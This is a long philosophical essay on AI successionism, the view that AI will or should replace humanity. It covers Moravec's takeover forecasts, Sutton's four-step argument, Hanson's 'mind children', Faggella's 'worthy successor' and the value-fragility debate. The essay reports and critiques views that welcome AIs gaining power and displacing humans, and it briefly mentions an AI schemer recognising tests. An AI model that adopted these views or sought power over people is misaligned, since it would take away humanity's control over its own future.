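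Moravec expected the trouble to begin in space, where companies would put dangerous research. Some of them would go bankrupt and leave their machines without supervision. Together with the former humans, these machines would form an ecology in which anything that couldn't keep up was "likely to be eaten". According to Platt's mid-1990s profile *Superhumanism*, Moravec thought the machines would then spread back towards Earth and humanity wouldn't last long, but "the takeover will be swift and painless". Later the machines might recreate humans in simulation, out of interest in their own past.

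When Platt described this as humanity's demise, Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents die of old age whether or not they have children, and their children continue the human line, whereas in Moravec's story that line ends.

Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot and later became a critic of AI, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons, but Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) suggests one. He thought that people become who they are through having human bodies and growing up among other humans, so even a great intelligence without that history would always be alien to human concerns. If he was right, machines are not our children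 in the way that matters most.

The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because he didn't hate anyone or propose to kill anyone. He told Platt that he was only suggesting that people have a choice, since nobody would have to buy a robot. But when Platt asked about people who don't love progress, Moravec said, "they'll get used to it!" His answer about choice also works only for the early part of his story, when people can decline to buy a housecleaning robot, because they couldn't decline the later takeover.

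### The hardware forecasts

Moravec gave dates that can be checked. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

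Both arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine of about that speed for roughly $5 million. In 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console whose graphics chip could do 12 trillion operations a second. The console is only a rough match, because these are simple arithmetical operations on a chip built for graphics, but it came ten years early, which leaves some room for error.

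In 1993 Moravec added a timetable for robots, with their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Decade | Power he forecast | What the robots would be like | When processors got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptiles, able to move around and handle objects | About 1999, in desktop computers |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammals, able to learn on the job | About 2006, in desktop computers |
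| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primates, able to model the world | About 2020, in expensive workstations |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Humans, able to reason | Less clear, because the fastest chips now work differently |

The last figure is less than a third of Moravec's own estimate for the brain. A year later, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) raised it tenfold, to 30 million MIPS, and by 1998 he had settled on 100 million. He believed that computing power grew a thousandfold every 20 years, so a tenfold increase should have delayed human-level robots by nearly seven years. Yet in 1994 he left his predicted decade unchanged, which suggests that the date didn't depend much on the calculation. He also told Platt that in the 1970s he had wrongly expected machines to match humans by the mid-1980s.

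Moravec was least successful at predicting what the robots would do. He expected the first generation to cook gourmet meals, tune up cars and weed lawns, but in 2010 the typical household robot only vacuumed the floor. He expected reasoning to come last, in the 2030s, but by 2025 language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had partly foreseen this, because he knew that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. But he thought the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robots that started with the abilities of insects and reptiles and gradually improved. Language models instead learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them better candidates for our cultural offspring than the robots he had in mind.

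### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. His case for succession doesn't depend on a date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, asked him to explain it, and he gave an argument in four steps:

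1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument, and Sutton called them "clear and sure to happen". Even if each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 66%.

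The first step is true today, but the argument needs it to stay true and to rule out any agreement that could stop or steer AI. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though they had no shared view of how the world should be run. AI is far more profitable than those chemicals were, so an agreement would be much harder to reach. But Sutton himself doesn't seem to think central control is impossible, since in a June 2025 lecture in Singapore he urged people to resist calls for it, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

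The second step is probably right if "eventually" allows enough time and civilisation survives. Sutton is fairly cautious about when. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In his own design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", a program sets itself problems and learns by solving them. It requires networks that can keep learning without forgetting what they already know. When he presented it at MIT in May 2026, he said "we don't have it yet", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Other researchers may get there by a different route, perhaps without understanding how intelligence works.

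The third step looks strongest. Nobody has found a reason why intelligence should stop at the human level, and programs have already passed that level in games. Patel mentions AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which then beat AlphaGo.

The fourth step is the hardest to judge. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans don't usually rule the rest. Politicians, for example, decided what to do with the atomic bomb that physicists designed. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees than the gaps among humans, and he may be right. But he also has to assume that a superintelligence would pursue power for its own purposes, or that people would keep giving it more power. Moravec thought that companies run by superintelligent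 machines might obey human voters for decades, because people would build the machines to want to obey.

Gaining power also doesn't require getting rid of everyone else. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, in a 2023 discussion with Sutton, said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moas of New Zealand, which humans hunted to extinction, are a clear exception. Still, many species have survived alongside humans, and Sutton's conclusion doesn't require anyone to die, since everyone could choose augmentation and become a successor.

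### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

Even if all four steps are correct, the is-ought gap means they don't show that anyone should be pleased. The lab employee Teslo quotes expects AI to rule humanity permanently, and about the best he can say for this outcome is that it is much better than his greatest fear, "that we might all die".

Inevitability is sometimes a reason for calm. Someone who knows that she will grow old may be wise to stop raging about it. But Sutton wants people to feel pride, not just calm. He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. People can still influence the outcome, and a welcoming attitude might do harm there, because people who are sure that something is good tend not to look for ways it could go wrong.

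Sutton also says that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building one would be a great success for science and the humanities. This is fair, but people can understand intelligence without handing over power to it. He also asks people to set aside their human viewpoint and take that of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Now life is giving rise to designed beings, and Sutton calls this one of the "four great stages of the universe". But a major stage can be a bad one, as the Sun's swelling into a red giant will be for any life left on Earth.

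He also thinks that humanity's record isn't very good and that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what would replace him.

Sutton's public statements changed little over the following months. In Singapore in June 2025 he had called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", and in September he admitted to Patel that there could be bad outcomes. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely, proudly and in a spirit of adventure. With "in which case", he argued more openly than he had to Patel that AI should be welcomed because it is inevitable. He also repeated his political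 message from Singapore, that people should prefer decentralised cooperation to central control.

### Origin and inheritance

Sutton told Patel that people can regard AIs as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or regard them as alien and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he found it odd that people have such strong feelings about something they can choose. Adoption shows that he is partly right, since adoptive parents become a child's parents through commitment rather than genes. But a man who decided to regard his car as his daughter would be choosing badly, because his decision wouldn't give the car feelings or a future. Whether it makes sense to regard AIs as offspring therefore depends on how much they have in common with children.

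People bring both children and artificial minds into existence, but they also create many things they don't regard as offspring. Sutton himself says that people make children by replication, without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand the AIs they make and can change them at will. If this contrast is as important as he says, it counts against calling AIs offspring. But it describes today's AI rather poorly. Engineers train large models instead of designing them in detail, and Patel called them "entities we don't fully understand", which makes them similar to children in that respect.

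Robin Hanson gives a better argument than common origin in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he says AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as anything in her that shapes how she and her descendants behave. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least 10,000 years. People are now giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry. Hanson says those AIs will pass these traits to the AIs they build, and so carry on our genes. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even when those descendants are very strange, so he thinks fighting AIs because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

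Whether artificial minds count as our offspring depends mostly on how "descendant" is defined. If anyone who carries on a person's culture is that person's descendant, then a teacher's pupils are her descendants, and so is a stranger who picked up her favourite joke. Culture spreads between people who aren't related, which is one reason people don't ordinarily treat it as kinship. Many parents would be glad to have influenced a stranger, but wouldn't make him an heir.

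Hanson's appeal to natural selection doesn't fully work either. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is following an instinct to feed whatever begs in its nest. The chick behaves like offspring, but raising it leaves the warbler with fewer descendants of its own. Whether AIs are more like the chick or the warbler's own young depends on how much of us they pass on, and for how long. People can also care about things that natural selection doesn't favour. Many use contraception, for example.

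He also compares AIs to people who leave Earth to live in space. He says it would be silly to keep everyone at home for fear that the space dwellers might one day outnumber those on Earth, because the space dwellers would be our descendants too. That is true, but only because they would be the children and grandchildren of emigrants. His critics dispute that AIs would also be our descendants.

Still, Hanson has a point about language models, which have absorbed more human culture than any person could. It fits Sutton's own machines less well. At MIT, Sutton said he wanted a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world, and learns from experience", The Tech reports. He and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and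 Khurram Javed*. A baby also starts out knowing very little, and an agent that lived among people would presumably learn a lot about them. But an agent that managed internet traffic, one of Sutton's examples, might learn almost nothing about human life.

Patel challenged Sutton on how children learn. He said no Arctic hunter could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so people have to copy their elders, and knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing" on top of the trial and error that humans share with other animals. He may be right about how intelligence works, but when people hope that their children will carry something on, they mostly mean what children learn from their elders.

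### Values and affection

Inheriting a culture doesn't guarantee sharing its values. A historian of Nazism may know more about Nazi culture than most Nazis did and still reject its values. Similarly, Patel told Sutton that the Nazis were human, but that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. So even if AIs count as part of humanity, that doesn't settle whether they should inherit the Earth.

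Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments anyway. He warned against feeling entitled to a future that suits us because we were here first, and thought it aggressive to insist that the future develop in one particular way. His objection is reasonable for particular plans, because different people would fight over them. But the hope that our successors won't be cruel is too general to be such a plan, and people who have little power now may still care who gets it next.

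Patel then used the comparison with children against Sutton, arguing that good parents try to give their son decent values in case he ends up with power, without deciding that he will be president. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people can still raise their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton seemed to accept this, and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is demanding, because most people haven't agreed to be succeeded by anything and it's unclear how anyone would ask them.

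Parents also have a lot to build on. A child is born able to feel pain, attached to the people who look after her and dependent on them for years, and she may turn out kind even if her parents fail badly. The makers of an AI can't assume any of this. According to NUS News, Sutton said in Singapore that AIs would cooperate if people brought them up in a world where cooperating was rational. But cooperation is rational mainly between parties who need something from each other. If the most intelligent things gradually gain the resources and the power, as his fourth step holds, they may eventually need nothing from us.

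Moravec expected robots to love us, and told Platt that a household robot would talk its owner out of a bad idea "because it loves you". He was describing a product that its makers would program to seem devoted and that customers would choose because they liked it. A child's affection means more to a parent because nobody designed the child to feel it. Parents' love for their children usually begins before they know what the child will be like, and it doesn't depend on the child's being clever. Successionists tend to admire artificial minds for being cleverer than we are, which is closer to how people feel about a star footballer than about a baby.

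This doesn't rule out people loving artificial minds, or being loved by them. But people could love such minds without thinking humanity should make way for them, just as parents who love a new baby don't usually think their older children should make way for it.

### Gradual replacement

At school, Moravec argued with another student who said that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the person would stop being human. *Mind Children* describes a similar procedure, in which a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain layer by layer into a computer until the skull is empty, and the patient never notices a break.

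This case strongly challenges the view that minds must be made of living cells. But if the patient survives, the machine at the end is her, not her child. If she doesn't survive, the surgeon has killed her and made a copy. Neither outcome supports the comparison with offspring, and neither applies to a mind that engineers train from scratch, because it didn't start out as a particular person.

People still confuse prolonging a life with having children. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party in Silicon Valley whose host called his guests lucky to be the last generation who needed to procreate biologically, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. But uploading would at best continue an existing life, while having a child starts a new one, so a world of uploads that never had children would have no new people.

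The replacement might instead happen to the species over many generations, each slightly more mechanical than the last. Something important could still be lost without a sharp break, because small changes can add up to a large one. A family that moves one street further from the sea every year never moves far at once, but its great-grandchildren may never see a boat. Gradual replacement would give each generation a chance to look at the next and object, which is an advantage over Moravec's swift takeover, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will be good.

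### What makers owe

Parents have duties to their children, so anyone who calls AIs our offspring should expect to have duties to them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made this argument in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015). They say that an AI with the same psychological and social properties as a human would deserve the same moral consideration, whatever it was made of. Its makers would owe it more than they owed a human stranger because, like parents or even gods, they would be responsible for its existence and for much of its character.

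A maker might answer that the AI should be grateful, because it wouldn't exist if it weren't going to be useful. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple who have a son, give him eight happy years, and then painlessly kill him because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The couple can't excuse the killing by saying that he had eight good years.

Moravec's plans look bad by this standard. In 1993 he wrote that people needn't feel very uneasy about holding machines "in disenfranchised bondage", even machines that think far better than people do. Enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, he said, but a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role", much as evolution has produced worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro 2006) criticises a later version of this future, from 1998. Asaro reads Moravec as endorsing the exploitation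 of robots even after they have recognised it, until they finally use force to improve their position. Asaro also doubts that most people would enjoy the leisure this exploitation was meant to provide. He thinks the rich would go on living at ease while the poor competed with robots for jobs.

The robots of the 1993 essay are happy in their work, so Asaro's charge of exploitation doesn't fit them as well. But Schwitzgebel and Garza object to that arrangement too. In a later paper, from 2020, they discuss a conscious probe designed to want to fly into the Sun for the sake of science. They argue that if people create minds with the moral status of humans, they should give them enough self-respect to see that their own lives matter too, and enough freedom to reject their makers' purposes. We would be appalled by parents who arranged for their daughter to be born wanting to be a servant, even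 if she was cheerful. A defender of willing robots can reply that nobody has made the probe worse off, because a probe with different desires would have been a different probe. But the same reasoning applies to the daughter, and most people would still be troubled by what her parents did.

Moravec can't easily avoid this problem by calling the robots tools without any inner life, because he asks how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed conscious and said that it was. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, does take roughly the view that robots are tools in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, where she argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person. Her position is consistent, but since a tool can't be anyone's heir, it leaves no room for mind children.

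There is also a practical objection to enslaving such minds. The mathematician Norbert Wiener said in 1960 that people want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but that the more intelligent it is, the more it will insist on doing things its own way. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the passage, in which Wiener adds that he doesn't suppose anyone will feel responsible for the machine's welfare. Sutton does seem to feel some responsibility. Rifat reports that at the 2023 discussion Sutton argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that some might be better regarded as citizens. He is more consistent than Moravec here, because he wants people to treat their supposed offspring as something like equals.

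Even generous duties to artificial minds don't require anyone to create them. On the ordinary view, a child who doesn't exist yet has no claim on her parents to be born. A couple deciding whether to have another baby are also entitled to consider the children they already have. If they had good reason to expect the new child to take over the house and evict the others, most people would advise them to wait.

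## What would make an artificial successor worth having?

Few people who want artificial successors would accept just any machine, though some come close. Vox reports that over drinks after Daniel Faggella's symposium in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have trained on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Almost any language model would meet that standard, whatever it went on to do. Most defenders ask for more, but they disagree about what.

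### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, has put more work than most into describing the successor he wants. In his essay "A Worthy Successor" he imagines a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place and decide the future of life. TechTarget quotes another of his definitions, in which the successor surpasses humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value.

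He likes to compare consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. Since torches burn out, he thinks what matters is passing the flame to a better one. The image is attractive, but it assumes much of what he needs to show. Nothing is lost when one torch lights another and goes out, because the second flame is as good as the first. But consciousness always belongs to someone, so when a mother dies, something is lost however well her daughter does.

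Faggella calls what should grow "potentia", a word he took from the philosopher Spinoza and uses for all the powers by which a thing keeps itself going. Examples include a clam's shell, a hawk's eyesight and a physicist's mathematics. On this view, evolution has been adding new powers, including consciousness, since life began, and a worthy successor would add others that humans can't imagine. In talks he has singled out two traits, consciousness and "autopoiesis". Biologists coined "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts, but Faggella means something closer to open-ended evolution, the ability to keep developing new powers and experiences.

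Faggella thinks a successor's experiences could be better than ours. He told John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that people have much richer lives than the "wiggling amino acids" they came from, and that there is presumably as much richness again above us. But amino acids don't experience anything, and the enormous step from no experience to some tells us little about how much further experience can go. Comparing people with fish would be fairer, though nobody knows how rich a fish's life is.

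He doesn't think a worthy successor will come automatically. In the same interview he sorts opinions by where people want to end up (no minds beyond the human, enhanced humans with AI as a tool, or minds that go far beyond us) and by how they want to get there (strict control, international collaboration or complete openness). He wants to go far beyond humanity through collaboration, but he thinks it may make sense to stop at enhanced humans for a while, and he wants enough coordination to avoid an arms race. This is much more cautious than effective accelerationism. Yet he told TechTarget that he doubts people will have much control, and hopes only for "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right about control, a list of required traits won't help much, because nobody will be able to reject an unworthy successor.

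### Could anyone check?

Suppose people do have control and are considering a candidate. Engineers can measure its capability and intelligence, at least on tasks whose results they can judge. They can learn something about its ability to survive by attacking it and cutting off its supplies, but a machine that survives ten years of such tests may still fail in the next million years. It is harder to tell whether the machine will keep developing, because artificial systems that seem open-ended often plateau later.

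Nobody can measure moral value directly. Faggella's word "subsequently" suggests that value follows from the other traits. If so, a test of a machine's powers would also test its worth. But a machine that could defeat every army on Earth and felt nothing would have a great deal of potentia and so, by this reasoning, great worth. If Faggella answers that it would be unworthy without consciousness, then consciousness matters separately from the machine's powers, and it is the one trait on his list that engineers don't know how to measure.

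Measurable substitutes for value tend to go wrong when someone tries to maximise them. Complexity is a popular choice because brains and societies are complex. One exact definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that would print a full description of the thing. By this measure, a library of random letters is more than four times as complex as a library of novels of the same length. A random letter takes about 4.7 bits to specify, while Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a letter of ordinary English takes only about one, because readers can usually guess it from the letters before. Entropy is no better a substitute, because it is highest when everything has spread out into a thin, even gas. Its opposite, order, is greatest in something like a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where nothing happens.

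People who propose complexity as the measure of value will say they didn't mean the kind found in gibberish. No doubt that's true, but they know it only because they already value novels above gibberish, so their values don't come from the formula. "Potentia" avoids such absurd results mainly because nobody has defined it precisely enough to calculate. A sympathetic reader might think Faggella wants life to grow more complex in ways that respect individuals. That ideal is better, but mostly because it includes respect for individuals.

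An artificial successor might still be worth having even though these formulas fail. Someone might know a particular AI for years, find it wiser and kinder than herself, and prefer that it carry on after her instead of any children she might have. She could decide this without a formula, as she does when choosing friends. But a company would probably have designed the AI to please her, and an AI that is pleasant to know isn't necessarily fit to govern on a galactic scale.

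### Alexander's list

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander contrasts two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and fill it with political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art that humans couldn't follow. In the other, an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall between the two, and would judge whether it was a catastrophe by a short list of traits.

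A successor worth having would first need to be conscious. If consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, anything clever enough to outcompete humans will have it, but if only a few kinds of processing produce it, machines could easily lack it. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since people also have strong brain waves in deep sleep, when they experience little or nothing. But he is right that a machine doesn't obviously need whatever makes us conscious.

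Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model at once, which looks promising, but copies working together might be more like a hive than a nation. He doesn't explain why individuality matters to him. One possible reason is that friendship and argument need two parties who can surprise each other. Another is safety, because a million copies of one mind will all make the same mistake.

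Art, science, philosophy and curiosity come next. Even the paperclip machine would study physics, because that would help it make paperclips, but it would have no such reason to write songs. Like Bostrom, Alexander traces much human art to the urge to show off. He also suspects that music is a by-product of how our brains work. Machines that are less individual than we are might lack that urge, and intensive training for a single goal might remove any by-products.

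Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that the human would supply whatever the machine lacked. Alexander doesn't expect this to happen by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, a merged mind would soon be less competitive than a pure machine, and the merger would be out of date by the time surgeons could perform it.

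Alexander is uneasy even about a successor with every trait on the list. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than humans. He thinks almost anyone would still want humanity to fight back, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

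This condition is easier to check than consciousness, because people can see whether they are being attacked. But it rules out less than it seems to. In Alexander's own optimistic story, humans may die out because they prefer sex robots to real relationships. In the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, every contract might be voluntary and every property right intact. Anyone who objects to these futures needs a reason other than force.

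### Do good values arise by themselves?

Alexander's worry about art is one case of a more general argument. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. What people value has many parts, including love, freedom, novelty and having experiences that are about something real.
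2. People have this mixture because of the particular way they evolved, so a mind with a different origin probably won't have it.
3. A powerful mind that doesn't care about one of the parts will give it up for a small gain in something else.
4. Losing even one part can ruin the whole.

Boredom is his best example. Successors who shared every human value except the wish not to repeat themselves might find the best possible hour of experience and replay it until the stars went out. An intelligent machine wouldn't need boredom to discover things, because it could calculate when exploring was likely to be useful and stop for good when it no longer was.

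The third step is sound. If a machine divides 100 units of effort among four goals, a fifth goal gets none unless it happens to help with the others. The fourth step depends on how the parts of value combine. If they add, a future that lacks one of five equal parts still has four-fifths of its worth. If they multiply, losing any one part leaves nothing. Consciousness seems to multiply, because without it there would be nobody to enjoy the rest. Humour probably adds, since a galaxy of kind, curious minds without humour would be worse than one with it but would still have worth. Value therefore seems fragile to the loss of some parts and fairly robust to the loss of others, so "almost nothing of worth" is too strong as a claim about every part.

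Yudkowsky's opponents often accuse him of favouring his own species. His colleague Nate Soares answered the charge in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023). Soares would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own kind of fun, even if he couldn't understand it. He doesn't expect this, because fun, wonder and the generosity that lets people wish strangers well are also products of our history. Machines won't have them unless someone works out how to build them in. His dispute with a successionist such as Richard Sutton is therefore partly about facts. Both might welcome the robots of Alexander's first story, but Soares expects something more like the second.

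Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, takes the successionist hope more seriously in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He separates two reasons we might be glad if AIs spread through the universe. They might want what we want, or they might flourish in their own way and we might be happy for them. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it the universe would be reasonable, and he thinks the question of which AIs meet this standard is among the most important in moral philosophy.

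Christiano doesn't expect just any AI to meet this standard. He suggests that people who do are thinking of AIs as children, when they could just as well think of them as corporations. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread across the galaxy in pursuit of some strange goal derived from profit. He admits that neither comparison is accurate. He also warns that companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, so our feelings about a candidate will be a poor guide to its merits.

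Christiano can imagine an unaligned AI that deserved to succeed us. Suppose people simulated the evolution of an alien civilisation, with creatures who had to live together and raise their young. Its members wouldn't share our values, yet many of us might be content to let them inherit the future. Christiano considers favouring a civilisation that would have been generous to others if it had been in our position. If producing such successors proved easier than aligning an AI with human wishes, humanity could fall back on that.

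All three writers think that good values won't appear by default. Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines would almost certainly have to get them from us, while Christiano thinks that a different history might produce something good enough. We have only one civilisation to study, so it's hard to say who is right. Christiano also thinks an AI might not be completely indifferent to us. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he pointed out that people care a little about creatures far weaker than themselves, and that an AI which cared even a trillionth as much about us as about its other goals might spare the Earth. He may be right, but what such an AI did with the rest of the universe could still be worthless.

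Language models, which didn't exist when Yudkowsky wrote, complicate his second step. Early in training, they learn a great deal about love and boredom from human writing. But learning what people value isn't the same as valuing it, and the later stages of training reward them for doing useful work.

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça would try to pass on human values deliberately. They consider a future in which no carbon-based creature can live on Earth, and propose silicon successors that inherit "human-like cognition and orientation". Engineers would give an AI the behavioural dispositions typical of human beings and as much knowledge as possible, without uploading anyone. The successors wouldn't displace anyone, since humanity is doomed in this scenario. But typical human dispositions include spite and tribalism, so the engineers would have to choose among them. A machine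 could also behave exactly like a person without having any experiences.

### A wiser civilisation

In "An even deeper atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why we should trust other humans if, as Yudkowsky argues, small differences in values lead to worthless futures. People already disagree about a great deal, and might disagree more after thinking for a thousand years with the help of superintelligent machines. If Yudkowsky is right, each of us should fear a future run by our neighbours nearly as much as one run by machines. Most people don't, which is some reason to doubt the extreme version of his claim that value is fragile.

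Carlsmith's own idea of a worthy successor is a civilisation that grows wiser, rather than a machine. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, he describes AIs as tools that help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. Faggella calls this framing rare among people who work on alignment.

Improving people's judgement first and deciding about successors later has a practical advantage, because nobody has to pick the right successor in advance. But this approach leaves open what wisdom is and who decides that a civilisation has more of it. An AI that helps people with philosophy will also influence their conclusions. If everyone's views drift towards those of the AI they consult, they may mistake that change for an increase in wisdom.

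### The case for reflective AIs

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Carlsmith, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values as a result. The blogger is not arguing for replacing humans, who might keep control of the resources nearest to them.

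The blogger expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution did not select for morality itself, but engineers can aim for it, so there is less of a limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could be. Superintelligence will also bring hard decisions, such as how to divide space without a ruinous race, and some may require faster thinking than any human can manage.

Most of the argument rests on comparing three futures. In the best, minds shape the world according to the correct moral values. In the second, they follow a fair compromise among reasonable moral views. AIs would work out what people would believe after careful reflection, then give each view influence in proportion to its support, as in a parliament. In the third, nobody aims at moral value in particular, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future has less than 10% of the value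 of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second. If so, a future under human control, which the blogger expects to be the third kind, would have less than 1% of the possible value. Even a 5% chance of the best future would be worth more, on average, than the certainty of the third.

Yudkowsky and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog both think that nearly all possible value lies in a small range of futures. Yudkowsky infers that successors must inherit human values in detail, while Bentham's Bulldog infers that they must be free to leave our present values behind. If valuable futures are less rare than either of them thinks, the case for handing the future to artificial successors is much weaker, since an ordinary future of imperfect people would already be worth a good deal.

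Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AIs should meet before they take over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What the AIs should show | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour even when they could get away with bad, or a reliable reading of their motives | A clever schemer may recognise a test |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and some views that people don't hold | A new moral view may be a discovery or a mistake |
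| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to evidence | People can't foresee what the new values will be |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Someone has to say which reasons are good |
| Intelligence | Great superiority before they make most decisions | The greater it is, the less people can check their work |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company | Running a company well takes different virtues from running a world |

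The second condition is the hardest to apply. The blogger suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Suppose such an AI concludes that a practice nearly everyone approves of is monstrous. Early opponents of slavery reached a conclusion like this, but so have many cranks. If people accept the AI's conclusion only when its arguments persuade them, they are still making the decision themselves. If they accept it without being persuaded, they are relying on the AI's track record, and nobody has a track record of moral discovery that others can check the way they check weather forecasts.

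None of the six conditions requires the AIs to be conscious. That makes sense for rulers, because an unconscious machine might govern well for the benefit of others. But the blogger also hopes that AIs will gain political rights, and that digital minds will become so numerous that they make nearly all decisions. Consciousness matters for voters, because if they felt nothing, nobody would benefit from their votes, and whoever could afford to make the most copies would win every election.

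### What if people are wrong about consciousness?

Some defenders think consciousness decides whether an artificial successor would be worth having. The Trajectory's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance to start a far more varied and powerful future.

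The title moves rather quickly from consciousness to stepping aside. Octopuses are probably conscious, and hardly anyone thinks people should step aside for them. Rees presumably means machines that are conscious and also greater than we are. Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether the lives of such beings could be worth more than ours, as most people think a human life is worth more than a frog's. They might be if the beings had much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure. But even someone who would save a person before a frog may think it wrong to wipe out the frogs, and having priority over us in an emergency wouldn't necessarily entitle these machines to take our place. Consciousness also doesn't guarantee a good life, because a conscious machine might be miserable.

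People could be wrong about machine consciousness in two ways. They might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, as in Nick Bostrom's scenario of an economy of unconscious competitors, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Or they might deny that conscious machines feel anything and keep vast numbers of them as tools, perhaps in misery. Both would be terrible, but people can guard against the second without risking the first. A machine that may be conscious has a claim to decent treatment, and people can treat it decently without giving it control of the planet.

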